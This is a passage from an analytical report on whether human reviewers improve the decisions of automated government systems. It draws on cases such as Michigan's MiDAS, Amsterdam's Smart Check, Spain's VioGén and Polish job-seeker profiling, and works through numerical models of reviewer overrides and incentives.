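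Setting these limits in advance makes them harder to argue away. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* describes how the agency handled warnings without such limits. The agency's policy head testified that he had advised against the fraud decision trees and that nobody had acted on his advice. He and another official had also looked into whether the agency tended to treat every overpayment as fraud, and the other official testified that they found it didn't. The director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, said she was unaware of any "issues" with MiDAS, but around August 2015 she ordered the agency to shut off automatic fraud findings after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. If a rule had required suspension after a bad sample, the decision would have depended less on whom she listened to.

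### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare model on real applicants in 2023 and decided not to keep it. The model, Smart Check, scored applications on 15 characteristics, including assets and previous benefits, and recommended which to investigate, but it couldn't refuse anyone. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes a process in which one employee checked the recommendation, another investigated and a third made the decision.

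Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city monitored whether the model was unbiased and whether it detected problems better than caseworkers. To measure bias, the city compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. The first version had been biased against people without Dutch nationality, so the city changed the weight of different cases in the training data.

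In the pilot, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and that Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. It also found that the model led to more investigations and was barely better than the old process at choosing whom to investigate. The city's more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

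The disagreement about performance is hard to resolve, but both accounts of the bias could be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model wrongly flagged 98 of 800 women and 80 of 800 men. Women would then be wrongly flagged about 22% more often than men, but the difference is only about 1.4 standard deviations, so it could easily be due to chance. A pilot of 1,600 applications may have been too small to settle the question.

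Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, announced in November 2023 that he was stopping the project because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. The pilot's manager had wanted about another year of testing. The city council agreed with the alderman in April 2024. According to the register, the model's use ended in September 2023, so Groot Wassink was refusing to restart a system that was already off, which is easier than stopping one that thousands of people depend on.

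Still, Amsterdam assigned the burden of proof better than Michigan did. The people who wanted to use Smart Check had to show that it was fair, and an inconclusive result was enough to end it. That is a good standard for a trial, but a system in full operation needs a numerical threshold, because it would hardly ever run if every inconclusive sample stopped it.

### Who can stop the system

Samples arrive monthly at best, but a reviewer may notice a fault much sooner. The EDPS checklist calls for a formal mechanism that lets the staff supervising a system pause or halt all of it, without risk of reprisal, when they suspect a systemic problem. This "stop-the-line" authority takes its name from factories where any worker who spots a defect can stop the assembly line.

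Suspicion is a deliberately low standard, because someone who notices the same error three times in one morning can't yet prove anything. But one mistaken reviewer could hold up thousands of payments. To limit the damage, the benefits office could let any reviewer halt one kind of decision for a day. A named manager must then extend or lift the halt and record the reason.

Article 26 of the AI Act sets a similarly low standard for the deployer's own duty to suspend. In the European Commission's text, "reason to consider" that a high-risk system may present a risk is enough, even when staff follow the instructions. The article doesn't require proof or an injured person, but it doesn't set an error rate either. If an office has written down its own threshold and a sample crosses it, the office will find it hard to deny that it had reason to act. That could tempt an office not to take samples,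 although the same article requires deployers to monitor their systems. A system like MiDAS, which followed fixed decision trees, might not count as AI under the Act.

### Keeping payments going

Suspension can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. During the pandemic, Michigan put "stop payment" orders on the accounts of people it suspected of fraud, which froze their money for weeks or months. BridgeDetroit reports that Tonya Bosman, a server who had lost her job, tried more than 30 times to upload identity documents and had to ask her landlord for more time to pay the rent. These were holds on individual accounts, but a careless suspension of the whole system could freeze everyone's payments at once.

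Paying claims without checking them enough is expensive too. Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023) reports an audit that found the state had overpaid more than $6 billion after March 2020 on claims it should have flagged for review.

The best reply to the objection is that an office should design a fallback before it switches the system on. "Staff will do it by hand" is rarely a realistic one. The benefits office approves about 7,800 payments a month and can review about 420 cases, so one month's approvals would take its reviewers nearly 19 months. The fallback has to be a simple rule that does little harm, and the right rule depends on which decision is suspended:

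| Suspended decision | Fallback |
|---|---|
| Stopping an existing payment | Keep paying the last amount that the office verified. |
| Approving a new claim | Check the person's identity, pay a provisional amount and review the claim later. |
| Imposing a penalty or collecting a debt | Wait until a person has checked the file. |

If the office suspended the 500 payment stops that the software proposes each month, it would pay about 333 people who aren't entitled to the money. At €600 each, this would cost €200,000 a month, but 167 entitled people would keep their income. Provisional payments can leave new claimants with a debt, so the office should tell them the amount is provisional and should not reclaim it from anyone who answered honestly.

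An office also needs to know the error rate of the process it would fall back on. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers, who by the city's analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that returning to the old process was also a decision, with biases of its own. If the software is wrong 8% of the time and the old process 10%, switching back makes things worse, unless the software's errors do more harm. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare them. An office can avoid this by leaving a small random share of cases to the old process.

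Before restarting the system, the office should find the cause of the errors and run the corrected software in the background, where its outputs affect nobody, until the error rate in a new sample falls below the threshold.

It also has to deal with decisions the software has already made. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that a fault in importing data had often left MiDAS without all the information it needed. Turning off automatic findings in August 2015 didn't correct the findings already on file. The state kept taking money from Kristen Mendyk, another of the five claimants, until July 2016. She had misreported her wages, by mistake according to her testimony, but she later signed a settlement admitting fraud.

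A pause in collection could have prevented much of the harm. In the 2023 appeal ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), the court noted that the four remaining claimants did not lose money until months or years after the fraud findings. The state eventually settled a separate lawsuit by agreeing to suspend collection and review the old findings. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Others were still waiting when the University of Michigan (2024) described a further $20 million settlement that had taken nearly nine years.

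## Whether human overrides improve decisions

Michigan's investigators often left the software's mistakes in place. Reviewers can also change correct decisions to wrong ones, though some of the earlier calculations for the benefits office assumed this would never happen. When most of the software's outputs are correct, reviewers can add as many errors as they fix by changing only a small share of the correct ones.

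### Counting good and bad overrides

An override is good if it corrects a wrong output and bad if it replaces a correct output with a wrong one. If there are more than two possible outputs, a reviewer can also replace one wrong output with another, which does not improve the decision.

Suppose the benefits office refers 1,000 cases to a reviewer, and the software is wrong about 100 of them. The reviewer corrects 60 of these errors but also overturns 90 of the 900 correct outputs. The office could truthfully report that its reviewer caught 60% of the software's mistakes, but the total number of errors has risen from 100 to 130, because 40 of the original errors remain and the reviewer added 90.

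To generalise, let *p* be the software's error rate, *H* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *F* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. Before review, a share *p* of the cases is wrong. After review, (1 − *H*)*p* of the old errors remain and the reviewer has added *F*(1 − *p*) new ones. Review therefore reduces errors if (1 − *H*)*p* + *F*(1 − *p*) is less than *p*, which simplifies to:

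***H* × *p* > *F* × (1 − *p*)**

In the example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and the right side is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so review makes things worse. Solving for *p* shows that this reviewer helps only if the software is wrong in more than *F*/(*H* + *F*) of cases, which is one in seven here.

This is another reason to choose referrals carefully. About a third of the office's stopped payments are wrong, so if the reviewer checked 1,000 of them at the same rates, errors would fall from 333 to 200. Only about 1% of approvals are wrong, so reviewing 1,000 of those would increase errors from 11 to about 103.

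The condition counts all errors equally. If some errors do more harm than others, the office should multiply the left side by the harm a good override prevents and the right side by the harm a bad one causes. The reviewer's 60 good overrides would outweigh the 90 bad ones if a good override prevented more than 1.5 times the harm a bad one caused. That could well be true if a good override saves someone's rent money and a bad one costs the office a single overpayment.

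For yes-or-no decisions, overrides reduce errors if more than half of them are right, so the office can check the condition by auditing only the overrides. Here 60 of 150 (40%) are right. To estimate *H*, the office also has to audit cases where the reviewer agreed with the software. Suppose an independent team reworks 170 of the 850 confirmed cases and finds eight errors. That suggests about 40 errors in all 850, so the reviewer caught about 60 of 100. The auditors shouldn't see the software's output or the reviewer's decision until they have reached their own decision, because automation bias can affect them too.

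Judging one reviewer takes longer. If ten reviewers share the office's 5,000 cases equally, each handles 500 a year and, at the rates above, overrides 75. An audit of all 75 would find about 30 good overrides. A reviewer whose overrides were right half the time would have 30 or fewer good ones in about one year in twenty, so a year's work is barely enough to show that a reviewer's overrides do more harm than good.

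### Sensitivity and response bias

A reviewer who makes bad overrides may be poor at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or may override on too little evidence. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, and it gives a separate measure of each problem.

The theory treats each case as producing some level of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs tend to produce more suspicion than right ones, but the two bell curves overlap. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. *Response bias*, written *c*, depends on how much suspicion the reviewer needs before overriding. If *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, then:

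- *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) = 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53
- *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] = −½ × (0.25 − 1.28) = 0.51

A *c* of zero would mean the reviewer was as likely to miss an error as to overturn a correct output. This reviewer's *c* is positive, so they already lean towards accepting the software's answer. They still override too often, because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one. To make the fewest mistakes, they should override only when the evidence they see is at least nine times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a correct one.

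The table shows what happens to the 100 original errors with different reviewers:

| Reviewer | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original reviewer | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 130 |
| Same sensitivity, needs more evidence | 30% | 2% | 1.53 | 1.29 | 88 |
| Same sensitivity, needs less evidence | 80% | 24% | 1.53 | −0.07 | 240 |
| More sensitive | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 | 65 |

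The reviewer who needs more evidence catches half as many errors as the original reviewer but leaves far fewer mistakes overall. With this sensitivity, no reviewer can get the total much below 88 errors. Reducing it further takes better information, more time or more skill.

A manager who tells staff to override more often, or a regulator who treats frequent overrides as proof of real oversight, may only change reviewers' response bias. If the 1,000 cases resemble the ones they review, this pressure would move reviewers towards the third row of the table.

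### Call workers with faulty scores

An agency rarely knows at the time of a decision which of a tool's outputs are wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault made it possible to find out afterwards. In August 2016, the county's child-welfare hotline introduced a tool that scores each referral from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will be placed outside the home or referred again. A call worker then decides whether the county should investigate. If the placement score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating.

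Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions, using data on 11,802 referrals. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, call workers chose to investigate almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. After visiting the families, social workers accepted more than half of those whose score should have been higher for services, compared with 15% of the others. The call workers had evidently noticed something that the displayed score did not reflect.

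The workers were less good at noticing scores that were too high. They treated overestimated scores much like correct ones, except at the top of the range, where the tool labelled referrals as mandatory to investigate. They overrode the label, by not investigating, for 34% of all these referrals and 43% of those that shouldn't have had it. At those rates, false labels would account for most of the overrides only if at least about 40% of the labels were false, which seems unlikely because most displayed scores were correct or nearly so. However, a worker might reasonably decide not to investigate even when the score was correct, for example because the county had recently investigated the same family.

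The study is good evidence that these workers were somewhat sensitive to the tool's errors. It is weaker evidence that their overrides reduced errors overall, because its main measure is the tool's own recalculated score. The rate at which families were accepted for services is a more independent measure, but it is available only for families the county investigated.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers did well because they had heard the call, could still find the correct history in the county's records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff who have always worked with a score may not do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators who had never run a plant by hand.

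### Judges who overrule bail advice

The most careful field study of overrides, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), is less encouraging. It covers 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

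Bail judges in this city had the narrow legal aim of releasing most people while minimising missed court dates and new arrests. But a strict judge sees less misconduct than a lenient one without being any better at predicting it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83 defendants in 100, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the county had instead released the 83 with the lowest risk scores. This isolates something close to sensitivity, because it holds the willingness to release constant.

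Some outcomes are also missing. Some of those 83 people were in jail, so nobody can observe whether they would have missed a court date. Cases were assigned to the judges on a given shift effectively at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from those of similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. Lenders have the same problem, because they never learn whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid.

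Overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The 2025 journal version has the same main result.

The better judges resembled the weaker ones in politics, demographics and years of experience, although far fewer had worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked, such as notes about a defendant's mental health. In a survey, the better judges put more emphasis on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to start detaining low-risk defendants after hearing about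 another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the belief that discretion generally improves decisions, but they come from one kind of review. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. The study is therefore evidence about how well people reinterpret a file, and much weaker evidence about reviewers who phone an employer or listen to a claimant.

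### What the experiments add

In experiments, researchers know the right answers and can vary the reviewer's role. Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested what happens when people may adjust an algorithm's recommendation instead of having to accept it. According to their summary on Oxford Law Blogs, *Putting a Human in the Loop*, 292 students at the Swiss university ETH took part in autumn 2021. The students used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done on a maths test. They could get advice from a statistical model or from other people, and the researchers made the two sources' recommendations almost identical.

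When participants had to accept the algorithm's advice unchanged, they chose to use it 66% of the time. That share rose by seven percentage points when they could adjust the advice, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They adjusted recommendations with large errors less often than those with small errors, and tended to change them by less. The participants were students with no information of their own about the people in the profiles, which made it hard for them to improve on the algorithm. Many reviewers also lack such information because they see only a score and a short summary.

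The results of any one experiment may depend on its task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

The average hides an important difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the better one. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's by 0.54. One of the studies they discuss used the same design for several tasks:

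| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average, although both are often recommended for helping reviewers.

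In these experiments, people usually made the final decision on every case. A benefits office could instead refer to its staff only the cases they handle better than the software, such as those with a missing payslip. This could make its review more like the bird task than the hotel task.

Newer AI hasn't changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. As of 26 October 2026, people with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. Results tended to be better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which suggests having the software assemble the file and a person question the claimant,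 although the researchers stress that the comparison doesn't establish cause. The analysis covers experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

### What a 95% agreement rate can prove

Many institutions know how often staff agree with their software but not how often either is right. One example is Spain's VioGén system, which police in most of the country have used since 2007 to assess the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. An officer fills in a form with 35 indicators, the system assigns a risk level, and that level determines how much protection the woman gets.

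Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit, reports that police officers kept the system's risk level in 95% of cases and concludes that they were delegating their judgement to it. That figure comes from a 2014 thesis, which predates the current form. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, attributes a similar figure to Spanish officials. Juan José Medina, a criminologist, told the BBC that nobody has good answers about how the police use the tool (*Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*).

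The figure is also a flawed measure of deference because officers could raise the level but never lower it. When an officer thought a level was too high, the case still counted as agreement. Spain's current protocol, the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), in effect since 30 June 2025, keeps this rule. Police may raise a level if they see signs of danger that the form doesn't capture.

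Suppose that 60 out of 1,000 automated levels are too low and that officers raise 50 levels and leave the rest unchanged. Their agreement rate is 95% regardless of which 50 they raise. All 50 changes could be corrections, but if the officers picked levels at random, they would correct about three and raise the other 47 needlessly.

The agreement rate does limit how many errors the officers could have caught. If 200 of the 1,000 levels were too low, officers who raised 50 caught at most a quarter of them. In general, *H* can't exceed the override rate divided by *p*. A 95% agreement rate is therefore alarming if the system is often wrong, but we can learn very little from it if the system is nearly always right.

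It's hard even to say when a VioGén risk level is wrong. The Star reports that 14% of women rated low risk later reported further harm. That may be a failure, or may be consistent with what "low" means. And if police protection prevents an attack on a woman rated high risk, her rating looks like a false alarm.

The most serious evidence comes from a judicial review of 98 women killed after a VioGén assessment. The Star reports that 55 of them had been rated at negligible or low risk. According to Eticas, those two levels covered about 87% of active cases in 2021. Women at higher levels were therefore overrepresented among those killed, which suggests that the system detects some of the danger. But an officer would have to pick out the few women who would be killed from about 60,000 active cases at the two lowest levels, and nearly every decision to raise a level would look unnecessary afterwards.

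Allowing officers to raise a woman's risk level but not lower it could still be the right decision, because an unnecessary visit is a small burden compared with a death that a visit might have prevented. A woman at medium risk gets a follow-up within 30 days, and a woman at high risk gets one within seven. The BBC reports that the system rated a woman named Lina as medium risk in January 2025, and that she died in a fire at her home three weeks later, before her follow-up was due. Police arrested her former partner. Nobody can know whether an earlier visit would have saved her. However, the rule also prevents officers from moving police time away from women whose risk level is too high.

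A change in how often people agree with an algorithm can also be hard to interpret. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Some decisions therefore agree with the algorithm only because it made an explicit recommendation.

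An office can measure how much the software's output influences reviewers by hiding it in a random sample of cases until the reviewer has decided. If reviewers agree with the output 95% of the time when they can see it and 80% of the time when they can't, it is changing their decisions in many cases. The office can then check whether reviewers make better decisions when they see the output.

### The case against relying on oversight

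Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks the evidence undermines most laws on the subject. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. His argument goes like this:

1. These policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. Most research finds that people can't reliably do this. They accept bad outputs, override good ones, and give extra weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises.
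3. The condition therefore gives little protection.
4. But it reassures lawmakers and the public, so governments adopt algorithms that they would otherwise have had to fix or reject.

On this view, a weak safeguard can be worse than none. Green's example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use scores if they may only support sentences that judges would have chosen anyway. If scores are meant to improve sentences, they have to influence the judge, whose discretion is then no longer a separate safeguard.

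He would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the system. If an algorithm needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve or abandon it, and the EDPS agrees.

The best reply to Green is that people sometimes know things the system doesn't. Allegheny's call workers had the correct records, and the best bail judges made good use of facts the algorithm didn't use. Green cites the Allegheny study but considers it outweighed by the other evidence. However, much of the contrary evidence comes from people who had little or no extra information, such as the students at ETH, so averaging those results with Allegheny's doesn't show what a well-informed reviewer can do.

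Extra information alone isn't enough, though. The weaker bail judges saw the same reports as the better ones, but mostly added noise when they tried to use the additional facts. Green therefore seems right to demand evidence, even if he is too pessimistic. An agency that wants credit for its reviewers should have to show that their overrides help.

Reviewers may also be worth keeping as insurance against faults like Allegheny's. The reviewer in the first example adds a net 30 errors per 1,000 cases when the software is wrong 10% of the time. If a fault raised that to 40%, the same reviewer would correct 240 errors and add 60, a net reduction of 180. With the same number of cases each month, the reviewer would be worth having only if the software was faulty for more than one month in seven. The reviewer who needs more evidence before overriding is much better insurance, preventing a net 12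 errors per 1,000 cases in normal times and about 108 during the fault.

Those figures are right only if reviewers are as good at spotting the new fault as they were at spotting ordinary mistakes. Michigan's investigators weren't, because they often averaged wages just as the software did. The claimants' weekly payslips would have exposed the error.

The benefits office could therefore ask reviewers to base each override on specific evidence that the software lacked or misread, such as a payslip or a call to the employer. This would rule out a few good overrides that rest on a hunch, but probably more bad ones, and it would give auditors something to check.

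## Authority, time and incentives to overrule the system

A reviewer may see from a payslip that the system was wrong to stop a payment and still approve the stop, because they have eleven more files to finish by five o'clock or a manager who questions every changed decision.

Reviewers have formal authority if they are allowed, on paper, to change an output, and practical authority if they can do so without facing unacceptable consequences. The legal tests for meaningful involvement require both, but a job description proves only formal authority.

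### Formal and practical authority

Some overseers lack even formal authority. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS reports that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme had the power to reject a debt notice, but their managers set targets that put the number of notices ahead of accuracy, and many staff processed the notices without a proper review.

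Practical authority depends on four things:

- **Time.** The reviewer can read the file and make a phone call without falling behind.
- **Access.** The reviewer can see the evidence behind the output, not just the output.
- **Permission.** Managers accept overrides in practice as well as in the written procedure.
- **Protection.** A reasonable override that turns out to be wrong doesn't damage the reviewer's career.

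Lack of time can discourage overrides even when nobody intends it to. Suppose a reviewer in the benefits office has to finish 15 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or one every half hour. Approving a stop takes one click, but overriding it requires a call to the employer and a written justification, which add half an hour. A reviewer who overrides five stops will leave five other files unfinished, and a manager who counts only finished files will see that as poor performance.

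### What an override costs the reviewer

A simple model shows how such pressures add up. Suppose a reviewer gains one point, in credit or satisfaction, for a correct override and loses nine, perhaps through a reprimand or a lost promotion, for a mistaken one. A reviewer who approves neither gains nor loses points, because nobody checks approvals. If the reviewer estimates the chance that the software is wrong at *q*, the expected gain from an override is *q* points and the expected loss is 9(1 − *q*), so overriding benefits the reviewer only if *q* is above 90%.

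The threshold that would serve the claimant is far lower. Suppose a wrongful stop does €2,000 of harm and a mistaken override costs the office a €400 overpayment. Overriding then does more good than harm if 2,000*q* is greater than 400(1 − *q*), which is true when *q* is above about 17%. Between 17% and 90%, a reviewer who follows their own interests will approve stops they ought to reverse.

The threshold moves if approving a wrong output also costs the reviewer something. Let *G* be the gain from a correct override, *B* the cost of a bad one and *M* the cost of a missed error. The reviewer overrides when *qG* − (1 − *q*)*B* is greater than −*qM*, which simplifies to:

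***q* > *B* / (*B* + *G* + *M*)**

To see the effect on claimants, suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 stopped payments and puts the chance of error at 95% in 100 of them, 60% in 200, 30% in 300 and 7% in 400. If those estimates are accurate, 333 of the stops are wrong. With *G* at one point and *B* at nine, the results are:

| Cost of a missed error (*M*) | Reviewer overrides above | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides | Remaining harm |
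|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 90% | 95 | 5 | €478,000 |
| 8 points | 50% | 215 | 85 | €270,000 |
| 44 points | 17% | 305 | 295 | €174,000 |
| 140 points | 6% | 333 | 667 | €267,000 |

Penalties for missed errors help up to a point. In the last row, the reviewer is so afraid of missing an error that they reverse every stop, and the office gains nothing from using the software.

These are average losses, so they depend on how often missed errors are discovered. In Michigan, appeals resolved only about 7% of the fraud findings. If 7% of missed errors reached the reviewer's manager, an average loss of 44 points would require a penalty of about 630 points each time, 70 times the loss from a mistaken override. No sensible employer would impose that, and it would be better to audit approvals, so that more missed errors are discovered, or to reduce the loss from a mistaken override. If the reviewer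 lost 0.2 points for a mistaken override instead of nine, they would override at 17% with no penalty for missed errors.

Extra work also raises the threshold. If making the phone call and writing the justification feels as bad as losing one point, the reviewer in the first row will never override, however certain they are. Real reviewers don't keep score like this, and one who cares about claimants will value a correct override at more than one point. But an office takes a considerable risk if it relies on its reviewers' consciences to outweigh its own incentives.

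### Poland's job-seeker profiles

Poland's job centres had most of these problems at once. From 2014 to 2019, software advised their staff on how to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help each person could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes them as follows:

| Profile | Share of unemployed people | Who was in it | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2% to 5% | People likely to find work fairly quickly | Little attention, though sometimes training vouchers or money to start a business |
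| II | About two-thirds | People who lacked some skills or education but seemed promising | Most of the resources |
| III | Around 30% | People with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness, disability or addiction | Very little in practice |

The software used 24 pieces of data, including age, gender, disability and interview answers. Some questions sounded open-ended, but the clerk had to pick the answer from a list. There were 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work.

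Clerks could accept or refuse the profile the software calculated. Early statistics suggest that they changed just under one in 100. AlgorithmWatch attributes this mostly to a lack of time to consider decisions in detail, but clerks also feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. The EDPS adds that they had little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they too feared scrutiny from above.

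It is hard to believe that clerks changed so few profiles because nearly all of them were right. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. If even 10% of the profiles were wrong, clerks corrected at most a tenth of those errors.

The Ministry of Labour had also given clerks conflicting signals. It intended the tool to be advisory and staff to have the final say, but it also wanted decisions to become more standardised, and every override made them less so. Overrides may also have done little for job seekers. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that in 2011, before profiling began, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received any form of active support. Moving someone from Profile III to Profile II may only have let them apply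 for a place that the job centre couldn't fund.

Profiling deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The people with the strongest reason to object therefore had little power to do so, and errors that clerks missed were less likely to come to light. This lowers *M* in the model.

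Practice varied a good deal between job centres. In many areas staff effectively let the computer decide, while in others they treated its result as one part of a broader assessment. Some staff adjusted profiles to suit what the job seeker expected. *How context matters* (2025), a mixed-methods study of the Polish system, argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that lead people to over-rely on software. It found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also affected how well frontline staff could oversee the system. The variation between job centres supports this, since the clerks all had the same software and the same formal power to reject its result.

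Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the Tribunal ruled that the profiling was unconstitutional because the government had decided which data the tool would use, a decision parliament should have made by law. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

### Whose interests the reviewer serves

A reviewer with plenty of time and nothing to fear may still let a bad output through because it suits the employer. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined how people in hiring and banking respond to discriminatory advice. It combined an experiment on 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany with later interviews and workshops.

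In the first stage of the experiment, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes as a test of work, then played a lending game in which they received a sum that tripled in value and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model: a "generic" one that used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, and a "fair" one that used neither characteristic.

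Each professional then made 12 choices between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had recommendations from a fair model, and a third had recommendations from a generic model. The researchers told those with recommendations which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had worked or how much that applicant had repaid.

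The professionals followed neither model closely, and they were no more likely to follow the fair one than the discriminatory one. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the overall grades were two points apart. Most would have earned significantly more by following either model every time. The discriminatory model still shifted choices towards men and Germans. Despite the warning, professionals who used it rated it as no less fair than the others rated the fair model.

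The study therefore shows that professionals were no more likely to reject discriminatory recommendations than fair ones, at least in a task where rejecting a discriminatory one earned them nothing and might have lost them money. This doesn't establish that professionals obey software in general.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that professionals often put company interests before fairness. This finding comes from interviews with 13 of the study's 1,400 participants and workshops with seven, though it is frequently attributed to all 1,400. Some interviewees would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy. One banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Interviews with 13 volunteers can't show how common that attitude is, and the study's experiment didn't test it because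 participants weren't working for an employer during it.

The interviews are still a useful warning about instructions. The interviewees tended to see themselves as representing the employer, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. If the benefits office's only instruction to staff is to reduce overpayments, conscientious reviewers may well conclude that it doesn't want them to reverse decisions to stop payments.

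### Penalties for firms that promise human oversight

Penalties can apply to an organisation as well as to its reviewers. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models a company that sells AI-produced work and promises that capable people oversee it. The client can't see whether those people would catch a mistake. The company can make its promise credible by agreeing to pay a set sum if the work fails, because a company without capable people would have to pay more often.

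The sum has to be large because failures are hard to prove. If the client can prove a failure half the time, the company must promise at least twice the contract's value to compensate the client on average. Failures are even harder to prove if the tool that checks the work runs on the same AI model as the tool that produced it, because both may make the same mistakes. If this cut the chance of proof from 60% to 48%, the sum for a €100,000 contract would have to rise from about €167,000 to about €208,000.

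The company also needs enough money to pay, and a court has to be willing to enforce the promise. The penalty ceiling in Bauer's model is the largest multiple of the actual loss that courts will enforce. English courts strike down a penalty if it is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest. Bauer supposes that keeping capable people available could count as such an interest, but only if clients can tell which companies have them. That in turn depends on courts enforcing large enough penalties, so the ceiling depends on itself:

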